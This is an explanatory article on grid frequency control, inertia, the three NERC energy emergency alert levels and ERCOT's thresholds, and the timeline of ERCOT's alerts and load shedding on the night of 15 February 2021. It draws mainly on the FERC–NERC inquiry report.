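# Energy emergency alert levels and the Texas blackouts of February 2021

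## How a power grid stays in balance and why operators cut customers off

An Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) is a formal warning from a North American grid operator that it is running short of electricity. There are three levels, and at the third the operator is cutting customers off or is about to. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand on the grid that serves most of the state. Early on 15 February 2021, during a severe winter storm, it went from the first level to the third in 65 minutes. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate transmission of electricity and gas, and the North American Electric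 Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards.

Ice and fallen lines caused some of those outages, but others were deliberate. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers because a power shortage can bring down even the plants that are still running, and its operators were trying to avoid losing the whole grid. At the worst point, the orders covered 20,000 megawatts (MW) of demand. One megawatt supplies roughly 200 Texas homes at times of heavy use.

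### What frequency measures

Wires do not store electricity, so power plants must supply as much as customers use at every moment. Gas, coal and nuclear plants generate it with heavy spinning rotors. All the rotors on one grid turn in step, many at 3,600 revolutions a minute, or 60 a second, which produces an alternating current of 60 hertz (Hz). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares such a grid to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency.

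When a plant fails, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. For the first few seconds, the spinning rotors of the remaining generators supply the missing energy, which slows them down and lowers frequency across the whole grid. Surplus generation raises frequency. Frequency therefore shows whether supply and demand match across the entire state, and ERCOT normally keeps it between 59.95 and 60.05 Hz.

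How fast frequency falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. That energy rises with the square of their speed, so a rotor that loses 1 percent of its speed gives up about 2 percent of its energy. This is where the 2 in the formula for the first instant after a loss comes from:

rate of change of frequency (Hz per second) = (missing power × 60) / (2 × stored rotational energy)

Suppose a 1,000 MW plant trips (disconnects suddenly) while the other machines hold 300,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. Frequency starts to fall from 60 Hz at (1,000 × 60) / (2 × 300,000), or 0.1 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take seven seconds to reach 59.3 Hz, where relays in Texas start to disconnect customers automatically. With half the stored energy, it would take three and a half seconds. In practice, the fall slows almost at once because electric motors on the grid also slow down and draw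 less power.

Engineers call this resistance to a change of speed inertia. According to ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), it comes from the kinetic energy in machines that turn in step with the grid, and the amount varies from hour to hour with the plants that are running. FERC and NERC compare two plant failures in Texas from 2009 and 2010. In one, 890 MW tripped while demand stood at 49,209 MW. In the other, 837 MW tripped, but demand was only 23,655 MW, so fewer machines were turning and frequency fell more than twice as fast. Wind and solar plants add no inertia of this kind, according to *Inertia and Non-Synchronous Generation*, a page from Texas RE, the regional body that monitors grid reliability. ERCOT's operators monitor total inertia in real time and compare it with a critical minimum.

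### Three layers of response

The first layer of response is automatic. A governor, the speed control on a generator, feeds in more steam, gas or water when the machine slows. Governors at conventional plants begin to act about 3.5 seconds after a loss of generation. A typical setting would change a plant's output by its full capacity for a frequency error of 3 Hz, so a fall of 0.1 Hz adds about a thirtieth of that capacity.

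A governor can raise a plant's output only if the plant has spare capacity. A 500 MW unit running at 475 MW has 25 MW of headroom, and at the typical governor setting it will have used all of it once frequency has dropped by 0.15 Hz. Every plant in Texas must respond once frequency is about 0.017 Hz from normal, a stricter threshold than the 0.036 Hz used on the other North American grids. Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, a draft revision of the Texas standard, would have ERCOT score each plant on a twelve-month rolling average of its performance.

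When a grid has less inertia, its governors must respond more to a sudden loss of generation. FERC and NERC modelled the sudden loss of 2,750 MW at three levels of demand to find how much governor response would keep the lowest frequency about the same in each case. The grid needed 1,300 MW of response at the highest demand, 2,500 MW at 35,000 MW of demand, and 4,700 MW at 17,000 MW of demand. Frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds at the highest demand, but after only 3.6 seconds at the lowest, about when governors at conventional plants are just beginning to act.

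These responses stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. The second layer, automatic generation control, does that. A central computer signals selected plants to raise or lower their output over the next one to ten minutes. In the third layer, which takes from ten minutes to hours, operators start more plants or call on demand response, in which customers cut their use on request, as they have agreed to do. This is partly to free up the fast reserves for the next failure.

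Since 1988 ERCOT has kept at least 2,300 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit on the system. ERCOT continuously tracks how much is available with a measure called Physical Responsive Capability, which largely determines its alert levels. Up to 60 percent of the 2,300 MW can come from customers, mostly large ones, whose equipment disconnects automatically when frequency drops to 59.7 Hz.

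If operators keep using reserves to cover a long shortage, the grid looks balanced but cannot absorb another loss. If they tell customers who serve as reserves to switch off early, demand falls, but those customers can no longer switch off when the next plant trips. Similarly, spare generation cannot replace the lost power if operators are already using it to meet ordinary demand.

### Cutting customers by order and by relay

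At that point, the operators' remaining tool is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of firm load, meaning customers who have not agreed to be interrupted. Cutting 1,000 MW of demand has the same effect on the balance as adding 1,000 MW of generation, and it takes minutes, while a cold plant may need hours to start. Operators may shed load while frequency is still close to 60 Hz, only to restore their reserves. They ordinarily rotate the outages among groups of customers so that nobody is without power for long.

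Manual cuts work when frequency falls slowly, but a fast drop leaves no time for telephone calls, so utilities also install underfrequency relays. These open a circuit when frequency reaches a set value, typically within half a second. In Texas in 2021, they had to cover at least 25 percent of load, in three steps. Plants also have relays, which disconnect the generator if frequency stays too low. The table shows both sets of rules, as FERC and NERC give them, on one scale. The percentages are cumulative minimums, and the delays for plants are the shortest the rules allowed.

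| Frequency | Customers | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 59.7 Hz | Customers under contract as reserves drop off | No automatic trips |
| 59.4 Hz | No relay action | May trip after 9 minutes at or below this level |
| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut 5% of load | Same 9-minute delay |
| 58.9 Hz | Relays cut 15% | Same 9-minute delay |
| 58.5 Hz | Relays cut 25% | Same 9-minute delay |
| 58.4 Hz | No further steps | May trip after 30 seconds |
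| 58.0 Hz | No further steps | May trip after 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | No further steps | May trip at once |

When a grid's frequency is between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz, the plants' nine-minute time delay is running, but no relay has yet cut any firm load. If governors have no headroom left, the frequency can stay in that range until the nine minutes run out, unless operators order cuts by hand. The Texas grid faced this risk in February 2021, when its frequency spent more than four minutes below 59.4 Hz. The inquiry later recommended coordinating the relay settings with the plants' time delays.

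A plant may disconnect when the grid is short of power because staying connected could damage its turbine. The long blades at the low-pressure end of a steam turbine have natural rates of vibration, which manufacturers design them to avoid at normal speed. At a lower speed, the blades can begin to resonate. Each minute of resonance adds a little permanent fatigue to the metal, so a relay with a time delay is a sensible way to limit the total. A plant's own pumps and fans also slow down with the grid, which can reduce its output.

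For a single owner the choice is easy, since a wrecked turbine may take months to repair and one plant has only a small effect on the frequency. But many plants can have similar settings, so their delays expire at nearly the same moment and a small power shortage suddenly becomes a large one. In the earlier example, with 300 gigawatt-seconds still stored after the trips, a loss of 10,000 MW would pull frequency down by one hertz per second. Starting from 59.4 Hz, the frequency would take about two seconds to reach the level at which every remaining plant may trip immediately.

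The customer relays might stop such a fall. On a grid with 60,000 MW of demand, they would disconnect at least 15,000 MW, which is more than the loss. But they would have to do so within those two seconds, while the system was already highly unstable. About 17,000 MW of generation was at risk in this way on 15 February. FERC and NERC write that its loss could potentially have caused a complete blackout, but they stop short of saying it would have.

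### What a total blackout involves

After a complete collapse, most large plants need outside electricity to restart, as FERC noted in December 2023, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Recovery therefore begins with black-start units, which are generators that can start without the grid. Each sends power down a line to a larger "next-start" plant, and operators then reconnect customers in small blocks as generation grows.

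The early stages are delicate because a newly started island of grid might hold only one gigawatt-second of rotational energy. If operators connect a block of customers that draws just 10 MW more than the plants are producing, the formula gives an initial frequency drop of 0.3 Hz per second, three times as fast as in the example of the 1,000 MW plant. To avoid blacking out an island again, operators have to match each block to the generation available, let the frequency settle, and later join the islands while their generators turn in step.

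All 28 of ERCOT's black-start units used natural gas as their primary fuel, according to OK Energy Today's *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (2023), which drew on a Reuters report. This was a further weakness because gas was in short supply during the storm and some of the equipment that produces it runs on grid electricity. FERC notes that the 2021 inquiry found some black-start units were unavailable during the storm. That finding led to FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study they carried out with nine electricity and gas organisations in the state.

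ERCOT officials said in the week of the storm that a total blackout could have left Texans without power for weeks or even months. That estimate is hard to assess because ERCOT has never had to restart its whole grid, and the time needed would have depended heavily on how many black-start units had fuel and were not frozen. Even a much shorter total blackout would have been worse than the ordered cuts in one respect, because it would have cut power to everyone, including the hospitals that operators can spare when they order cuts.

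### Who gives the order, and why Texas stands nearly alone

In 2021 ERCOT managed about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, more than 46,500 miles of transmission lines and more than 700 generating units, though it owns no power plants or wires. The grid has grown since. Its record demand, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, is 85,500 MW, set in August 2023. ERCOT sends instructions to the plants through qualified scheduling entities, which also submit the plants' offers to the market.

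When customers must be cut off, ERCOT decides how many megawatts to cut and when. Transmission operators, the utilities that run the lines in their own areas, carry out the order by opening circuits that they and the local distribution companies choose. Their plans leave out circuits with critical loads, such as hospitals, police stations and water works. They are also supposed to avoid manually cutting circuits that carry underfrequency relays where possible, because a circuit that is already off cannot help when frequency plunges.

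So the organisation that orders a cut does not know in detail which customers will lose power. A gas facility, for instance, counted as critical only if its owner had notified the local utility. If the owner had not, ERCOT could not know that its order might switch off equipment that supplied fuel to power plants.

ERCOT could import little power from outside Texas. It runs one of North America's four main grids, known as interconnections. The others are the Eastern, the Western and Quebec's. Texas has kept its grid separate for political reasons, since a grid that does not cross state lines escapes most federal regulation. Four links join it to its neighbours, two to the Eastern Interconnection and two to Mexico. Together they could bring in at most 1,220 MW, less than 2 percent of the demand ERCOT met on the evening before the blackouts.

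The links also do not steady the frequency, because they carry only the power that operators have scheduled and the machines on either side do not turn in step. When a plant trips in Ohio, rotors all over the eastern half of the continent each give up a little energy, but when one trips in Texas, all of that energy has to come from rotors in Texas. Because the Texas grid is smaller, the same loss makes its frequency fall faster.

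It is less clear whether more links would have prevented the blackouts. The two grid operators to the north and east, the Southwest Power Pool and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, faced the same cold and imported nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions further east. At their worst points they cut a combined 3,418 MW of firm load, compared with ERCOT's 20,000 MW. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of imports, because ERCOT had lost far more generation than either of them. FERC and NERC add that sending power to Texas would probably have reduced what these two neighbours could import, and both were already cutting off their own customers.

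## The three alert levels and how they were used before 2021

NERC created the alert levels so that grid operators could tell one another how short of power they were. On the Eastern Interconnection, dozens of organisations each balance their own area, and one that runs short may ask its neighbours for help. The neighbours need to know whether it may fall short of reserves or is about to disconnect customers. The alerts were already part of NERC's early operating policies, which the industry followed voluntarily. An early draft of the *Emergency Operations Business Standard* from the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), which writes commercial rules for the industry, left the alerts to NERC and dealt only with the business side of an emergency.

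In 2005 Congress gave FERC the power to approve and enforce reliability standards. Three of the standards that followed covered emergency planning, shortages of capacity and energy, and load shedding. NERC (2014) asked FERC to replace them with a single standard, EOP-011-1, which took effect in April 2017 and was still in force in February 2021. Its Attachment 1 defines the three alert levels.

Texas had its own name for the procedure, the "Emergency Electric Curtailment Plan", which made it clearer than NERC's term did that customers' power could be cut. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2008), a filing on its market rules, proposed adopting NERC's term instead.

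### What each level means

A balancing authority matches electricity supply to demand in one area, and a reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a region. Under Attachment 1, only the reliability coordinator can declare an alert, either at the request of a balancing authority that is short of supply or on its own initiative. ERCOT fills both roles in Texas, so it declares its own alerts.

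At level 1, the area is using all its available generation to serve firm load, honour firm sales and hold reserves, and the operator is concerned about keeping its required reserves. At level 2, the area can no longer supply all the energy it expected to and has begun to manage demand, for example by calling on customers who have agreed to interruptions. It can still keep its minimum contingency reserve, the capacity that covers the loss of its largest single source of power. At level 3, it cannot keep that reserve, and it is cutting off firm load or is about to.

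Before asking for level 3, a balancing authority must have started every plant that can come online in time and used its demand response. But the coordinator does not have to go through the levels in order. As conditions improve, the balancing authority asks for a lower level. Once it can serve its customers and meet its reserve requirement again, it asks the coordinator to end the alert.

The standard also requires each balancing authority to have a written plan that covers fuel supplies, public appeals and the effects of extreme weather. The plan must also provide for manual load shedding that is fast enough to deal with the emergency and overlaps as little as possible with the automatic relays. The coordinator has 30 days to review each plan. In Texas, this meant that ERCOT reviewed its own plan as well as those of the utilities. The standard required plans to consider extreme weather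 well before 2021, but it did not specify how severe the weather they considered had to be.

### ERCOT's levels in February 2021

NERC's definitions contain no megawatt figures, so ERCOT had to choose its own. In an October 2020 chart, ERCOT (2020) classes reserves above 3,000 MW as normal. If reserves fell below that and ERCOT did not expect them to recover within 30 minutes, it would send power companies an advisory. Below 2,500 MW, it would issue a watch and release reserve plants that could start within 30 minutes.

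Under ERCOT's protocols, its binding rules for the market and the grid, a watch also required utilities to prepare for load shedding. But ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2020), a set of revisions to the protocols, made clear that neither an advisory nor a watch meant the grid was in an emergency, which began with EEA 1.

The table combines the October chart with the megawatt figures from ERCOT's *2021 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2021). ERCOT published those figures in May 2021 for the coming summer, so the amounts available in February may have differed.

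| Level | Trigger | Measures released | Megawatts expected | Public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Reserves below 2,300 MW | Remaining generation and unused reserves | No figure | "Conservation needed"; ERCOT considers a public appeal |
| | | Imports | Up to 1,220 | |
| | | Plants that can switch from another grid | Up to 434 | |
| | | Emergency Response Service, 30-minute customers | 820 | |
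| EEA 2 | Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Load Resources | 898 | "Conservation critical"; ERCOT issues a public appeal |
| | | Utilities' load management programmes | 270 | |
| | | Voltage reduction | 100–200 | |
| | | Emergency Response Service, 10-minute customers | 820 | |
| EEA 3 | Reserves below 1,430 MW to declare the level; below 1,000 MW, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 30 minutes, to order cuts | Load shedding, normally as rotating outages | As much as ERCOT orders | "Rotating outages in progress"; the appeal continues, with a call centre if needed |

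Emergency Response Service pays commercial and smaller industrial customers to reduce their electricity use within 10 or 30 minutes of a request. Load Resources are the large industrial customers who count towards the operating reserves. Voltage reduction lowers the voltage slightly so that some equipment draws less power. At EEA 2, ERCOT could also ask utilities to move blocks of customers onto a neighbouring grid, but the overview gives no figure for this.

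The measures at the first two levels add up to 4,662 MW at most. The real total may be 820 MW lower, because the overview lists 820 MW for each of the two kinds of Emergency Response Service, and this could be one combined total printed twice. More than a quarter would come from imports, which depend on the neighbours having power to spare. Even the higher total is less than a quarter of the 20,000 MW of cuts in February 2021.

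The public might hear of a shortage late. ERCOT's managers could ask people to save power at any time, but at EEA 1 the chart only required staff to consider an appeal. An appeal became mandatory at EEA 2, when reserves would already be below 1,750 MW.

### Where level 3 began

ERCOT's public documents give different thresholds for level 3. The October 2020 chart gives 1,000 MW, while the May 2021 overview gives 1,375 MW. FERC and NERC use 1,430 MW in their report on the storm. The protocols show that 1,430 MW was correct and that 1,000 MW was the trigger for something else.

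EOP-011-1 requires level 3 when an operator cannot maintain its minimum contingency reserve. ERCOT first set this minimum at 1,375 MW in its protocols, based on its estimate of the effect of losing one of the two nuclear units at the South Texas Project. Better data on those units raised the estimate. ERCOT's *NPRR968* (2019) therefore changed the trigger to 1,430 MW from 1 January 2020, so the overview was more than a year out of date.

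ERCOT had to declare level 3 when reserves fell below 1,430 MW, but it did not have to disconnect anyone at that point. It would order power cuts if reserves fell below 1,000 MW and it did not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, describes the old rule in the same two steps, while the October chart shows only the second step.

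When reserves were between 1,000 and 1,430 MW, they could not replace the grid's largest unit, but the rules still let ERCOT wait before cutting off customers. The danger depended on the grid's inertia. In simulations for ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2023), engineers used the lowest inertia recorded during tight conditions between January 2019 and June 2022. They found that the grid needed 1,500 MW of reserves to lose its largest unit without risking automatic load shedding, which led ERCOT to propose a higher trigger.

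### Where the 2,300 MW came from

The trigger for EEA 1 is much older. It matches the minimum reserve that ERCOT set in 1988 so that the grid could lose two large units at once without cutting off customers who had not agreed to it. ERCOT (2004) similarly required in its operating guides that the grid survive any single credible failure without customer outages, except for interruptible customers and those served by only one line.

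With reserves below 2,300 MW, ERCOT might no longer be able to withstand the double failure it had planned for, so it could declare an emergency while every customer still had power. The trigger for EEA 2, at 1,750 MW, was 320 MW above the contingency reserve, which gave operators some room to use demand response before NERC's standard required level 3.

The power plants that supplied the 2,300 MW reserve changed considerably after 1988. ERCOT's *Utilizing High-Set Load Shedding Schemes to Provide Responsive Reserve Services* (2002), a review of the reserve by a working group of engineers, states that most generation in 1988 came from conventional steam plants owned by utilities. It also states that the 1988 study assumed full steam pressure whenever a governor needed it.

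By 2002, a megawatt of reserve could deliver less in the first seconds after a failure than planners had assumed in 1988. The group spoke to three companies with well over 60 percent of the region's generating capacity, and their answers indicated that most or almost all conventional steam plants had switched to less responsive operating modes. The engineers attributed the wider decline in governor response to a search for efficiency. The group set a minimum response for any plant that supplied reserves rather than model how each plant actually behaved. It then tested the 2,300 MW reserve against a loss of 2,500 MW. The reserve can be somewhat smaller than the loss because demand also falls a little as frequency drops.

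The same study examined how much of the reserve could come from customers rather than power plants. The limit at the time was 25 percent, or 575 MW. The simulations showed no problem at 50 percent, but the engineers ruled out 100 percent because disconnecting so much demand at once would push frequency too far above 60 Hz. By 2021 the limit was 60 percent, so calling on these customers at EEA 2 could use up much of the automatic reserve.

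In October 2007, an ERCOT committee approved raising the reserve requirement from 2,300 to 2,800 MW, according to ERCOT (2009). The trigger for the first alert was still 2,300 MW in 2021. By then it looked low for two units failing at once, because FERC and NERC simulated a loss of 2,750 MW, about the output of both South Texas nuclear units.

### What the 30-minute condition assumed

Reserves rise and fall throughout the day, and operators would issue many needless alerts if they reacted to every dip. Because the condition is that reserves are "not expected to recover within 30 minutes", operators have to forecast, and they can wait if a plant is about to start or the evening peak is nearly over.

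Half an hour was a natural choice because other time limits in the system were also 30 minutes. Some reserve plants had that long to start, and some Emergency Response Service customers had that long to reduce their power use. NERC's standards also allowed the one-minute average frequency to stay below 59.91 Hz for no more than 30 minutes in a row.

These arrangements suit a gradual decline. If reserves fell by 1,100 MW an hour and none of the measures had yet taken effect, ERCOT would reach the EEA 2 trigger 30 minutes after the EEA 1 trigger, just as the 30-minute customers were due to respond. Reserves would fall below 1,430 MW about 17 minutes later and below 1,000 MW after another 23 minutes. Operators would therefore have roughly 70 minutes from the EEA 1 trigger before reserves fell below 1,000 MW.

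At twice that rate, reserves would be down to 1,200 MW by the time the 30-minute customers had to respond. ERCOT would be at level 3 before the slower measures from level 1 had taken full effect. A sudden failure could be faster still, because only 1,300 MW separated the trigger for EEA 1 from the trigger for cuts, less than the output of one South Texas nuclear unit.

ERCOT's protocols let operators skip levels if there was no time to take them in order. Operators could go straight to EEA 3 once the average frequency had stayed below 59.91 Hz for 20 consecutive minutes, and they had to do so immediately if frequency settled below 59.5 Hz. That was only 0.1 Hz above the level at which power plants could start the nine-minute countdown to disconnecting. The October chart also gave operators some discretion over levels and actions.

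### Measures that depended on an alert

ERCOT says the alert levels give access to "resources only available during tight conditions". The clearest example is Emergency Response Service. According to the October chart, ERCOT would first call on customers in this service at EEA 1, even if its operators had seen the shortage coming an hour earlier. It would not order Load Resources to switch off until EEA 2.

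There are reasons to hold such measures back. Under the protocols, ERCOT was to rely on the market as far as it safely could, and high prices during a shortage encourage owners to run every plant they have. Paying customers to switch off sooner would tend to lower those prices, and frequent interruptions might make customers less willing to sign up. The drawback is that the help comes only after reserves are low, which matters most when they are falling quickly.

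An alert also let ERCOT send more power over its transmission lines. Operators normally limit the flow on a line so that it will not overload if another line fails, but this can keep some plants' power from crossing congested parts of the grid. At levels 2 and 3, ERCOT could use a higher limit, based on what a line can carry for 15 minutes, if operators could reduce the flow within that time. In some cases it could also stop guarding against the simultaneous failure of two circuits that run together, unless severe weather or another hazard made such a failure likely. ERCOT had to restore the normal limits once reserves had returned to 3,000 MW, the emergency had ended, and another serious alert looked unlikely.

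These exceptions provided extra electricity but reduced protection against a line failure. According to the rules, a storm could make the added risk outweigh the benefit.

### Cuts and alerts from 1989 to 2019

ERCOT had ordered controlled outages three times before February 2021. The cuts were 500 MW on 22 December 1989, 1,000 MW on 17 April 2006 and 4,000 MW on 2 February 2011. Severe cold caused the 1989 and 2011 outages. In April 2006, unseasonable heat raised demand while many plants were shut for spring maintenance.

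The 2011 event was the closest precedent for the 2021 blackouts. An arctic front froze equipment at power plants, and over four days 210 generating units in ERCOT's area failed, ran at reduced output or did not start. The resulting power cuts affected about 3.2 million customers and ended early in the afternoon of the day they began. FERC and NERC put the unplanned loss of generation in 2011 at 14,702 MW, the largest in any of the region's cold-weather emergencies before 2021.

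ERCOT declared alerts again during the cold of January 2014. On the 6th it reached EEA 2 but did not have to order rotating outages. In a later winter forecast, ERCOT (2022) based its estimate of imports on the power it had imported during the alerts of winter 2013–14. This was a small sample, and it could not show how much power neighbouring grids could spare in a different storm.

The next alerts came in the summer of 2019. As the Environmental Defense Fund's *Unleashing Demand-Side Resources* recounts, demand reached a record 74,820 MW on 12 August, during a heat wave. Reserves fell below 3,000 MW every day that week and below 2,300 MW on two afternoons. ERCOT declared EEA 1 both times but did not need to move to a higher level.

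By 2021, ERCOT's operators had some evidence that the early levels worked. The shortages in 2014 and 2019 had lasted hours and eased before operators had to cut off firm load. They had much less experience with level 3. They had last used it in 2011, for less than a day, and the largest cut then was a fifth of the one they would need in February 2021.

### What the 2011 inquiry recommended

FERC and NERC published their report on the 2011 outages that August. They noted that after the power cuts of December 1989, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), which regulates electricity in the state, had recommended that power companies prepare their plants better for winter. The recommendations were not mandatory, and companies gradually stopped following them. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

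The new report recommended insulation, windbreaks and heating cables for exposed pipes and instruments, along with staff training and inspections before each winter. It also recommended that states in the region consider whether to require plant owners to submit winter preparation plans.

The report also suggested that Texas and New Mexico consider whether minimum standards for winter preparation at gas wells and processing plants would be effective and affordable. The rotating outages of 2011 had stopped electric pumps and compressors at some gas fields, so the report urged the gas and electricity industries to work with state regulators on whether critical gas facilities could be exempt from future outages.

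Little of this became binding before February 2021. NERC produced a voluntary guideline on preparing power plants for winter. A 2011 Texas law directed the PUC to review generators' emergency plans and report on how ready they were for extreme weather, but did not require owners to winterise their plants. Texas set no winter standard for gas production, and gas companies still did not have to tell utilities which gas facilities were critical.

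Another freeze in January 2018 contributed to the loss of 15,800 MW of generation in the south-central United States, and grid operators there had to use voluntary load reductions. The following year, FERC and NERC staff recommended mandatory standards for winter preparation. NERC was still drafting them when the February 2021 storm arrived.

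## From the first alert to the edge of collapse: 15 February 2021, midnight to 2:30 a.m.

On Sunday 14 February, ERCOT expected trouble at the evening peak, and at 9:21 a.m. it told the PUC that it might have to declare an alert that day. In the afternoon it issued a watch because it saw no way to secure enough reserves until 9 p.m. But the peak passed without an alert. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW in the hour ending at 8 p.m., according to FERC and NERC, and the plants that were running stayed on. *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event*, a presentation to ERCOT's board by its chief executive, Bill Magness, gives a peak of 69,222 MW (Magness, 2021). As demand eased, reserves recovered towards 3,000 MW, and ERCOT cancelled the watch at 9:58 p.m.

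At about the same time, plants began to fail much faster. Over the next three hours, the grid lost roughly 6,000 MW of generation as plants shut down or reduced output, and frozen equipment caused more than half of these losses. By 1:20 a.m. demand was about 5,600 MW below the evening peak, but the grid still could not meet it safely.

The table gives FERC and NERC's figures for the night. Reserves are ERCOT's Physical Responsive Capability. Plant losses include units that tripped or reduced their output.

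| Time (a.m.) | Plant losses (MW) | Measures (MW) | Frequency (Hz) | Reserves (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:06–12:11 | 326 | Watch issued | 59.940 | |
| 12:15 | 473 in the previous ten minutes | EEA 1: 847 from 30-minute customers | 59.958 | 2,269 |
| 12:35–12:59 | 661 | | 59.908 | |
| 1:07–1:11 | | EEA 2: 52 from 10-minute customers, then 423 from Load Resources | 59.868 | 1,761 |
| 1:18 | 133 | | 59.932 | 1,377 |
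| 1:20 | 23 | EEA 3: 1,000 of firm load | 59.944 | |
| 1:26 | | | 60.001 | 1,281 |
| 1:35–1:44 | More than 1,500 | | 59.823 | |
| 1:45 | 1,712 from 1:44 to 1:49 | 1,000 of firm load | 59.820 | 1,267 |
| 1:50 | | 3,000 of firm load | 59.496 | 1,435 |
| 1:54 | 534 from 1:51 to 1:59 | 276 cut by automatic relays | 59.304 | 1,044 |
| 1:55 | | 3,500 of firm load | 59.306 | 1,403 |
| 2:00 | 1,165 from 1:57 to 2:01 | 2,000 of firm load | | |
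| 2:02 | | | Above 60.0 | 1,636 |
| 2:09 | | | 60.094 | 2,952 |
| 2:30 | | 1,500 of firm load restored by now | 60.062 | 3,017 |

The sources broadly agree on the order of events but differ in some details. Magness and the FERC and NERC chronology both put the start of EEA 3 at 1:20, but a later summary by FERC and NERC puts it at 1:15. FERC and NERC give the lowest frequency as 59.304 Hz, while one of Magness's charts shows 59.302 Hz. FERC and NERC also say ERCOT ordered the 3,000 MW cut at 1:50, just before frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, but Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021), a local news report, places the order immediately after the drop.

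The plant losses are less certain. FERC and NERC list failures totalling about 800 MW in the hour before EEA 3, while Magness gives 2,489 MW for the same hour. His figure fits better with FERC and NERC's own estimate of 6,000 MW in three hours, so the losses in the table are best read as a minimum. This also applies later in the night, when the listed losses from 1:35 onwards total about 4,900 MW, while those marked on Magness's chart from 1:26 total almost 6,100 MW.

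### What the first two levels delivered

Reserves fell below 2,300 MW, the trigger for EEA 1, at 12:09 a.m. A minute later, ERCOT issued its watch for reserves below 2,500 MW, which told utilities to prepare for load shedding. It declared EEA 1 at 12:15 a.m. because reserves were low. Frequency was then 59.958 Hz, within its normal range.

In principle, EEA 1 let ERCOT call on extra generation, imports and customers who had agreed to cut their use. But Magness told the board that all available generation was already online on 14 February. Imports were probably almost at their limit too. In nearly every reading that FERC and NERC give from 1:45 a.m. onwards, demand exceeds generation by about 1,200 MW without a matching collapse in frequency. Power from outside Texas probably made up the difference, and the links could carry at most 1,220 MW.

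The remaining 847 MW was to come from Emergency Response Service customers who had 30 minutes to respond. ERCOT called on them at 12:15, giving them until 12:45. Five units failed or reduced their output between 12:35 and 12:54, and another loss at 12:57 helped push frequency below 59.91 Hz at 12:59. The 847 MW must have slowed the decline, but it did not rebuild the reserves.

ERCOT declared EEA 2 at 1:07 a.m. Magness's timeline gives reserves below 1,750 MW as the reason, but FERC and NERC record reserves of 1,761 MW at that moment, just above the trigger. They attribute the declaration to frequency, which had been below 59.91 Hz for a little over seven minutes. ERCOT's published rule allowed fifteen minutes, so by their account the operators declared EEA 2 sooner than the rule required.

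The second level produced much less than ERCOT's planning figures indicated. The May 2021 overview listed 820 MW from Emergency Response Service customers with ten minutes to respond, but ERCOT deployed only 51.6 MW from that group that night. Adding the 847 MW from the slower customers gives about 900 MW. The overview's two entries of 820 MW therefore appear to be one combined total printed twice, which would mean the first two levels held several hundred megawatts less than the overview indicated.

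Load Resources, large industrial customers who count towards the reserves, provided most of the help at EEA 2. ERCOT warned them at 1:07 and sent electronic instructions to two groups at 1:11. Demand fell from 65,000 to 64,577 MW over the next five minutes, and by 1:16 frequency was back above 59.95 Hz.

That recovery used up part of the grid's protection against the next failure, because customers who had already switched off could not switch off again if the frequency fell to 59.7 Hz. In those five minutes, the customers' part of the reserve fell from 907 to 391 MW, while demand fell by 423 MW.

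When customers stop drawing power, generators can reduce their output and regain some room to raise it later. Subtracting the customers' share from the nearest readings of total reserves suggests that the generators' reserve rose from roughly 850 to 990 MW. It might have risen by about as much as demand had fallen if no more plants had failed. But total reserves dropped to 1,377 MW by 1:18, below the 1,430 MW trigger for EEA 3.

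So ERCOT helped bring on EEA 3 by using the largest measure it had left under EEA 2. Its operators had few other choices at 1:11, because frequency was already low and leaving the customers connected would have let it fall further. But disconnecting them then left less than half of the original industrial load to disconnect automatically when frequency later dropped through 59.7 Hz.

The first two levels together released about 1,320 MW between 12:15 and 1:20. Magness's figure for generation lost in the hour before EEA 3 is almost twice that. Measures of this size could roughly have covered the equivalent loss of 1,182 MW in 2011, when ERCOT had last reached level 3.

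### Why a small plant moved the frequency so far

At 1:18 a.m. one generating unit tripped while producing 133 MW, about 0.2 percent of demand. It had already been failing, and its output had dropped from 325 MW at 12:57. Frequency fell from 59.955 to 59.923 Hz, then steadied at 59.934 Hz.

A loss of 133 MW would barely have changed the frequency of a healthy grid. Plants in Texas were producing about 63,000 MW. Under the typical governor setting, a plant's output changes by its full capacity for a frequency error of 3 Hz. If every plant had used that setting and had spare capacity, together they would have added about 21,000 MW for each hertz of decline, and the loss would have lowered frequency by about 0.006 Hz. Frequency actually settled 0.021 Hz lower. No real grid meets that ideal, since many plants normally run close to full output, but the gap suggests how little spare capacity was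 left to respond.

Low inertia does not explain the fall in frequency. The energy stored in spinning machines ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds during the event, well above both ERCOT's critical minimum of 94 and the level of 120 at which it brings on extra plants. The rotors could still slow the first seconds of a fall, but the grid lacked the extra power that governors normally supply after that. FERC and NERC note that many plants had no headroom, and that governors had already responded to the low frequency before the unit tripped.

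A second small failure followed at 1:20, when a unit producing 23 MW tripped and frequency fell by 0.004 Hz in four seconds. FERC and NERC calculate that, for every 100 MW lost, frequency fell by 2.59 thousandths of a hertz per second at 1:18 and 4.35 at 1:20. They take the increase as a sign that the grid had become even less able to respond over those two minutes.

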